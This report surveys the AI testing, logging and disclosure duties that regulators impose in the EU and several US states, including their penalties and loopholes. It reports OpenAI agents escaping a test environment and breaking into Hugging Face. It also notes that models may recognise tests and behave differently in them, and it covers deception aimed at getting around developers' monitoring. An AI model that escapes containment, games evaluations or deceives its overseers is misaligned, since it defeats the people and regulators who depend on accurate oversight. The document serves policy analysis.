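# Mandatory Testing and Logging of AI Systems for Regulators: Requirements, Penalties and Evasion

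## What regulators ask to see, and the terms used

AI testing and logging rules require developers to test their systems, record what those systems do, and give the results to a public authority. The European Union has such rules, California has a narrower set, and other legislatures have passed or are debating their own. The rules apply mostly to the largest models. Several US laws single out frontier models, the most capable general models, and set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. EU law covers a broader class, general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. It classifies the most capable of these as having "systemic risk" and places more duties on their developers.

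A developer follows a model through training, sees its test results first, and holds the records of how staff and customers use it, while the regulator sees only what the developer shows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that how companies build, evaluate and safeguard frontier systems is largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Most duties under AI rules apply when a system is released, but regulators in some older hazardous industries get access earlier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and the Food and Drug Administration, which receives trial protocols and results from drug companies before and during testing.

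Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem. To show that a system falls within its powers, an authority may need to know how much computing went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for, but the authority cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the system falls within its powers. A register of developers helps only partly, because it names companies but doesn't list the systems they run internally. The EU's model evaluation unit was also small, with 36 staff just before it gained the power to demand access to frontier models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) accept that companies hold much of the technical expertise. Under their approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government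 checks the claims, though how much it can check depends on what it may ask for.

### The four instruments

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what an AI system received, did and produced, which investigators can use to reconstruct events. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify which log entries help to find which causes of harm by an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser. The user's prompt and the web pages or emails the agent read can reveal something that misled it, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a message. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an action, is relevant to every kind of cause the paper considers, but the researchers warn that it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Investigators cannot learn from a log how the system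 would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish it from a risk assessment, which sets out in advance which harms could occur and how bad they would be. An evaluation checks by experiment whether the failures happen, how often and under what conditions. They also found that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic call for evaluation but leave the method open. The EU AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and gives little further detail. Developers therefore largely design their own tests, and how much a good result shows depends on the quality of the test.

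Disclosure covers whatever a developer states to an authority or to the public, including safety policies, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports. It can reveal what the company knows and how it judges the danger. An authority has to ask for some of this through a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. Under the EU rules for general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, a provider faces a fine simply for failing to respond or giving a misleading answer. What incident reports cover depends heavily on how an incident is defined. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, includes harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. US state laws use a narrower term, critical safety incident, for events such as the theft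 of a model or loss of control over it. A draft international standard, which Garris presented in slides on the website of the US standards institute NIST, would standardize the data elements of an incident report. Much disclosure currently comes as summaries. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws call for summaries of internal risk assessments, without the underlying test data or raw incident logs, and they found no mechanism in either law for checking a summary against the facts.

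Inspection, or access, means that the authority or an expert it appoints examines the model or records directly. Only inspection lets an outsider check the other three. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

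How deep the access should go is disputed. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They first gave these auditors only a model's answers, then the raw scores behind the answers, then the layers of internal calculation, working back from the output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the auditor. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and more computing helped more than deeper access. For catching a developer who substitutes the model's response to some other input for the real one, access to the internals was decisive. For spotting lies by four large language models, the first layer of internal access brought most of the benefit. Most of the models tested were tiny, so the figures will not carry over directly to a frontier system. Still,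 the results count against offering outsiders only a plain query interface, because tampering was hardest to detect with that level of access.

Outside investigators may get little access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies to AI the professional auditing rule that an auditor with less than a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance.

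### Which object, in whose hands

Rules often depend on the difference between a model and a system. Under the AI Act, a model is an essential component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission treats a typical agent as both, because it contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface. The boundary is not always clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found definitions of "AI model" sparse and mostly derivative, which is a problem because the law gives model providers and system providers different duties. The distinction also matters for testing, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a company's servers. El Filali and Bedar add that an agent may fail a test because of a fault in the software around the model.

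Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release or instead of it. Kwon and Casper list several differences from public use. Staff may run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The system may have permission to edit code, start training runs or call on other AI systems. Nobody outside the company complains about it, reviews it or writes about it. State law has begun to cover internal deployment, but Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York attach duties to "extensive" internal use without defining the word. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July break-in was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

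How much a test result can be trusted also depends on who runs the test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that frontier developers do much of their own testing. Hiring outside evaluators helps, but the developer usually chooses them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that one contract barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not fairly describe all its dealings and that evaluators it had previously worked with decide what to publish. OpenAI said it sought no approval over the full text of reports and only redacted confidential material. Some laws and bills provide for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that government licenses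 or recognises to assess developers' safety practices.

Government testers have no commercial tie to the developers, but in the United States they also have no right to demand access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had completed more than 40 assessments under voluntary agreements by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or missing safeguards so that its staff can probe for national security risks. Results from those versions show what the underlying model can do, but little about how well the public product's safeguards hold.

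### One agent action in a log

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a record format for agents that write software. Both work at JFrog, a software vendor, and they describe a design but do not report using it in practice. In their worked example, someone asks an agent to limit how often outside programs can call a company's ordering service. The agent writes a new file, and the change enters the company's code.

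| Field | Entry in the example | Question an investigator can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 April 2026, 08:51:02 UTC, when the session opens | When did this start, and what else was going on? |
| Model version | Requested: Claude Opus 4.8. Used: a build numbered 20260701 | Which model acted, and had anyone tested that build? |
| Instruction | Limit the rate of calls to the ordering service | Did the agent do what the person asked, or something else? |
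| Tool used | "Write", on one named file | What did the agent touch, and did it have permission? |
| Result | Completed, with the identifier of the code change | Did the action take effect, and where is the outcome now? |
| Person responsible | Owner: Ada. Reviewer: Ada | Who answers for it, and did a second person look? |

In this made-up example, the build number looks like a date, 1 July 2026, nearly three months after the session it supposedly served, and the owner reviewed the change herself. An investigator who found these entries in a real log would have good reason to ask the company about both. The digital signature on the record would not have alerted the investigator to either. Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or true, and that it does not stop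 anyone from deleting the record. Their format also requires the time and the owner but makes the model, the list of tools and the reviewer optional.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design with two features that this one lacks. It includes a "delegation chain", which records whose authority an agent acts under. This is useful when one agent assigns work to another. The design also compares the agent's own account of a session with one recorded by separate monitoring software.

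The law requires much less. The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that existing provisions prescribe no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory, or delegation. ISO's general standard for such records, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, was in its final production steps in mid-2026.

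### Three ways the duties fail

Concealment means that a developer knows something that bears on safety and the authority is not told. It can be a crime, a breach of a reporting rule, or lawful. An explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 noted that a US company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly unless the case involves a data breach, investor loss, consumer harm or an industry-specific rule. According to Goyal and colleagues, even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the state defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Legal writers use the term "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without clearly breaking it.

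Gaming makes a test unrepresentative, so the result accurately describes what was tested but not the product in use. The classic form is the defeat device, a term from vehicle emissions law for anything that makes a vehicle behave better under test than on the road. Some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it without any instruction from the developer, so an authority that sees a clean result has to ask about the model's conduct as well as the company's. Giving CAISI a model without its safeguards is not gaming, because both sides know what they are testing.

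Unlogged deployment is use that leaves no record the authority can reach. The record may never have been made, may have been deleted when its retention period ended, or may sit in a company's internal systems where no rule obliges anyone to produce it. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its policies. They also found that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Customers have sound privacy reasons for wanting such agreements, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that even a six-month minimum retention period can end before anyone notices an attack planted gradually in an agent. Unlogged deployment is the hardest of the three failures to prove because the log that would show what happened is missing.

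As of December 2026, the duties are binding on developers in the EU and partly binding in some US states, while compliance is voluntary at the US federal level. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems does not start until December 2027. California's law is in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. At the federal level, CAISI tests what companies agree to show it, and the White House Accord that six companies signed on 29 September creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'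 Safety Accord*.

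## European Union law: logs, tests and fines

The EU AI Act covers AI systems and general-purpose models in separate chapters, and only the chapter on systems requires logging. That requirement applies to systems the Act calls high-risk and begins in December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models must instead document and test their models and report incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't.

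### Logging for high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes remote biometric identification, recruitment and border control. Or it may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law.

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help the supplier and its customers monitor the system in use and identify situations in which it becomes dangerous or is substantially changed. Except for biometric identification systems, the supplier chooses what to record, as long as the entries make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. One maker of a recruitment tool might record only that the tool ranked an application and when.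 Another might also record the model version, the score and the name of any recruiter who overruled the tool. Article 12 does not clearly favour either approach, and it has no rule on protecting entries from later alteration.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical entries, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. Many serious failures in such work happen because people were confused about who was responsible or because a reviewer did not really review, and a log of system events will not show either. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between person and system. This reading of Article 12 is stricter than its wording requires, but it fits the stated purpose of monitoring how a system operates.

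The Act requires both the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider's duty is in Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the deployer's is in paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition. If an employer uses a recruitment tool through the vendor's website, the vendor will usually hold the logs, but an employer that runs the tool on its own servers will usually hold them itself. The logs must be kept for longer if the system's purpose requires it, though other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

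Six months is short compared with how long an investigation can take. For systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the Act allows fines up to five years after an infringement. A company could therefore lawfully delete a log four and a half years before the deadline for fining the infringement recorded in it. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but only data that still exists when the order arrives.

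### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble, the duties were postponed because technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late, and keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified rise in companies' costs.

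The new dates also exempt more systems from the duty altogether. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. According to the preamble, if one unit was lawfully on sale before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A supplier that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could still be selling it unchanged years later without meeting the logging rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. For other systems, much will depend on which software updates count as a significant design change, because few AI products stay unchanged for long.

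### What developers of general-purpose models owe

The duties on models depend partly on how much computation was used to train them. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission is reviewing this second threshold, which is a tenth of the one in several US laws.

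Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises Article 53, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must draw up technical documentation for the authorities and separate documentation for companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

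Technical documentation describes how a developer built and tested a model. Unlike a log, it does not show an investigator what the model did at a particular time. Article 12 covers an agent that runs on a frontier model only if the agent is also part of a high-risk system. The coding agent in Kainan and Hershman's example would normally fall outside Article 12, however capable its model.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model and carry out and document adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model fail or misbehave, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The article's text on activeMind.legal also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious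 incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It sets no deadline in days.

Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a "serious incident" only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition does not cover near misses. If an agent broke out of a test environment and staff stopped it before it harmed anything, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report under Article 55.

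The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides much of this detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Under the July 2025 version, signatories have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. After release, they keep monitoring the model and give outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, and to its reasoning traces where these exist.

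The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, counted from when the signatory learns of the incident and of the model's involvement:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

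The second row matters most for frontier models, because it brings in security failures that may not yet have hurt anybody.

Signing the Code has limited legal effect. A provider may use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, but the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation states that the Code does not create the presumption of conformity that such a standard would. Signatories do get lighter supervision. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed should expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, according to Lawfare, and Meta was the most prominent company that had not.

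Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The AI Office therefore cannot yet hold every model in use to the same duties.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the Commission's powers over model providers in *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. The AI Office carries out most of this work, and the Act treats the names "Commission" and "AI Office" as interchangeable.

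Most cases will probably start informally. In an FAQ, the AI Office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, and WSGR expects the Office to use its formal powers only if these talks leave concerns unresolved. The Act also provides for an optional "structured dialogue" before each formal step.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for any errors. The scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request,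 but must give reasons.

The Commission can request information only to assess compliance, so what it can request depends on what the Act covers. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. It is therefore unclear how much the Commission can ask about a model that is still in testing.

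If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can also evaluate a model without an earlier request in order to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel issues a formal alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing in both cases. The Commission's demand for access must state a deadline and the fines for refusal, and the people who legally represent the company must provide the access. Before making that demand, the Office can question the company about its internal tests and safeguards, which should help it decide how much access to ask for.

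Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with the documentation duties. It can require measures to reduce a risk, but only where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can do both quickly. Recall is much harder once the public has downloaded a model, because the developer does not control the copies.

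A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, without any finding that they broke the law. This saves time and avoids litigation, but it leaves less of a public record of what went wrong.

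### Fines for refusing and for lying

If the Commission finds that a model provider acted intentionally or negligently, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and Lawfare put it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore in principle be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

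Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider on four separate grounds, with the same cap for each: breaking the substantive rules; ignoring a request for information or answering it falsely, incompletely or misleadingly; failing to carry out a corrective measure; and refusing access to a model. If the €40 billion company refused to give the AI Office's experts access to its model, it could be fined up to €1.2 billion, even if the model were perfectly safe and the company had done every test that Article 55 requires. The Commission might set a lower fine because the model was safe, since the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Without separate grounds, a company with a dangerous model would benefit from refusing access, because the Commission could then never prove the danger.

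The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before fining it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For AI systems, Article 99 sets a lower cap on fines for false answers than for breaking the Act's other duties. A company that misleads a national authority or a notified body, the outside assessor that certifies some high-risk systems, faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. For breaking the other duties, including the duty to keep logs, the cap is €15 million or 3%. The amending regulation kept these figures but limits fines for mid-sized companies to the lower of the two amounts.

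| Conduct | Provision | Cap | With a turnover of €40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing information or access, or giving false answers, about a general-purpose model | Article 101 | 3% or €15 million | €1.2 billion |
| Failing to keep the logs of a high-risk system | Article 99(4) | 3% or €15 million | €1.2 billion |
| Giving an authority false or incomplete answers about an AI system | Article 99(5) | 1% or €7.5 million | €400 million |

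Considering only the caps, a company that has failed to keep a high-risk system's logs has reason to lie about it if it thinks discovery is unlikely. Admitting the failure exposes the company to a fine of up to 3%, while giving a misleading answer adds only up to 1% more if the authority finds out. Whether fines of this size deter anyone depends heavily on the chance of discovery.

### Stronger powers over systems than over models

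The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems. The Office alone now supervises most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, which usually includes a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise the remaining systems, as well as those used in several sensitive fields, such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

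The Office has powers over the systems it supervises that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. The European Union's amending regulation lets the Office's officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms for the duration of an inspection. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the Office must apply for it. The Office may also order a company to explain how a system works and to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary.

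The Office can ask a company about a system by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a request made by formal decision, and the Office can add a daily penalty until it does. The cap on this penalty is awkwardly worded, but the most natural reading is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €5.5 million a day for the €40 billion company. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting amounts, but it gives the Commission no power to impose them on model providers.

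Here too, a company can be fined more for refusing to answer than for answering falsely. The 3% cap applies to disobeying a formal decision, and the 1% cap applies to an incorrect or incomplete reply. A company that wanted to withhold information would therefore risk a smaller fine by sending a partial answer than by sending none.

The difference between the two sets of powers matters because the same company often supplies both the model and the system. Officials investigating a chatbot could inspect an office in Dublin or Paris and copy the records there. To investigate the model behind the chatbot, they would have to rely on what the company sends and the access it grants. Officials may use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to allow its use in a case about the model, though no court has settled the point. The power to enter covers only premises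 in the EU, and several of the largest developers do most of their research in the United States.

### Whether the AI Office can use these powers

Critics doubt that the Office's small model evaluation unit has enough people, and *Lawfare* notes that the pool of independent evaluators able to test frontier models is even smaller. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *Lawfare* also compares the Office unfavourably with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition cases, but it imposed no fines in its first year of proceedings. The Office's new responsibility for AI systems adds to its workload.

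The amending regulation addresses part of this criticism. It says that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But it specifies no amount, and the funding is subject to the normal EU budget procedure, so the regulation does not guarantee new staff. The Office can also recover the full cost of its work from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has won a case.

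The Commission can also use members of its scientific panel and other outside experts for evaluations, so the size of its own unit is a poor measure of how much testing it could do. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission's notice marking the start of enforcement, describes a panel of 60 independent experts that had recently met for the first time. The Commission had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing. These advisers cannot replace permanent staff, however, who are needed to read the companies' answers, notice what is missing and run cases that may end in court.

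Dependence on the companies is harder to fix by hiring. The Office can run tests in its own environment instead of accepting the developer's results, which would let it choose the questions and keep them secret. But if it reaches the model through a programming interface, the model still runs on the company's computers, and the Office has to trust that it is testing the same version customers use. Access to the model's internals would make substitution easier to catch, as Goyal and colleagues found in experiments with small models. Article 92 is broad enough to let the Office request that access.

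The Office can get some information without going through the company's management. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. An employee may know that a document is missing from a reply, and a business customer may notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation. A small office could use such a tip to decide where to direct a request for information and to check the answer.

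## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier models. Each requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report the most serious incidents to the state. None requires developers to keep logs or raw test records, and none lets officials test models themselves, which the EU's AI Office can do.

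The other two laws follow California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency but gives the state no control over the models. Ziosi and co-authors defend that approach, arguing that a law should first produce evidence about the risks, because early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

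New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the act's original text with text that copies much of California's law word for word. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else.

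The full terms are in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
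| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report |
| What goes to the state in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same |
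| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Audits | None required | None required | Independent audit every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office handles registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency handles registration |

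### A framework the developer writes itself

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risk from internal use. These topics all concern "catastrophic risk", which the laws define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people harmful medical advice,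 one at a time, would not meet this definition.

A developer takes on more legal risk by making precise promises in its framework than by making vague ones. For example, a developer might promise to run certain hacking tests before each release and to offer any model scoring above 50% only to vetted customers. If it skips the tests, or sells a model that scored 60% to everyone, the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. But the developer could have chosen easier tests or a limit of 80%, and no official would have had the power to reject that choice. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", a breach would have been harder to prove. New York's wording may slightly discourage vagueness, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic.

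The developer can also change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company whose new model had crossed a limit in its framework could therefore raise the limit and justify the change up to 30 days later.

Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller frontier developers must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

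### What the states can punish

In California and New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, or breaks its own framework. Illinois allows penalties on the same grounds and also for failing to have the yearly audit done. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Running a weak test is not a violation either, unless the developer promised a better one in its framework.

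The penalty sections cover only large developers. A smaller developer, such as a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue, must still report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but these sections set no penalty for violations.

The state penalties are small compared with the EU's cap of 3% of turnover for large model providers. California's cap of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.0025% for one with revenue of $40 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the statutes don't explain how to count violations. If a company left a false statement about its framework on its website for a year, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or many.

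California, New York and Illinois all set the same maximum penalty for a false statement as for a missing report. This is a better design than the EU's rules on AI systems, which set a lower cap for lying than for breaking other duties. Under the state laws, a developer that hid an incident and then lied about it would probably have committed two violations.

### No duty to keep logs or test records

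California and New York require developers to keep records only when they redact a published document. A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. Illinois has the same rule and also requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

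A developer could therefore test a model, publish an accurate one-paragraph summary and delete the results the next day without breaking any of these rules, unless its own framework promised to keep the results. If the Attorney General later suspected that the summary was misleading, the best proof might be gone, and the case would depend on employees, outside evaluators and whatever the company had kept for its own purposes. This gap is odd because the laws are meant to produce evidence. New York could narrow it, because its new office may write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident.

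### Incidents and internal use

All three laws count four kinds of event as a critical safety incident. In the first, someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In the second, the developer loses control of the model. These two count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

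CalMatters reported that California's law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. That description omits the fourth category, which requires no actual harm, but the threshold for reporting is still high. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would normally not have to report it in any of the three states. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have to report the same theft within five days.

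The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. New York's law lists both that moment and the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred, but doesn't specify which applies if they differ.

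Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. In California the developer can set a different reasonable schedule by written notice, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records laws. The public will see only annual state reports with anonymised, combined information on incidents. These reports are due to begin in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

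### Protection for employees who report

Officials see mostly summaries, so they may depend on employees to learn what was left out. California and Illinois prohibit a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk.

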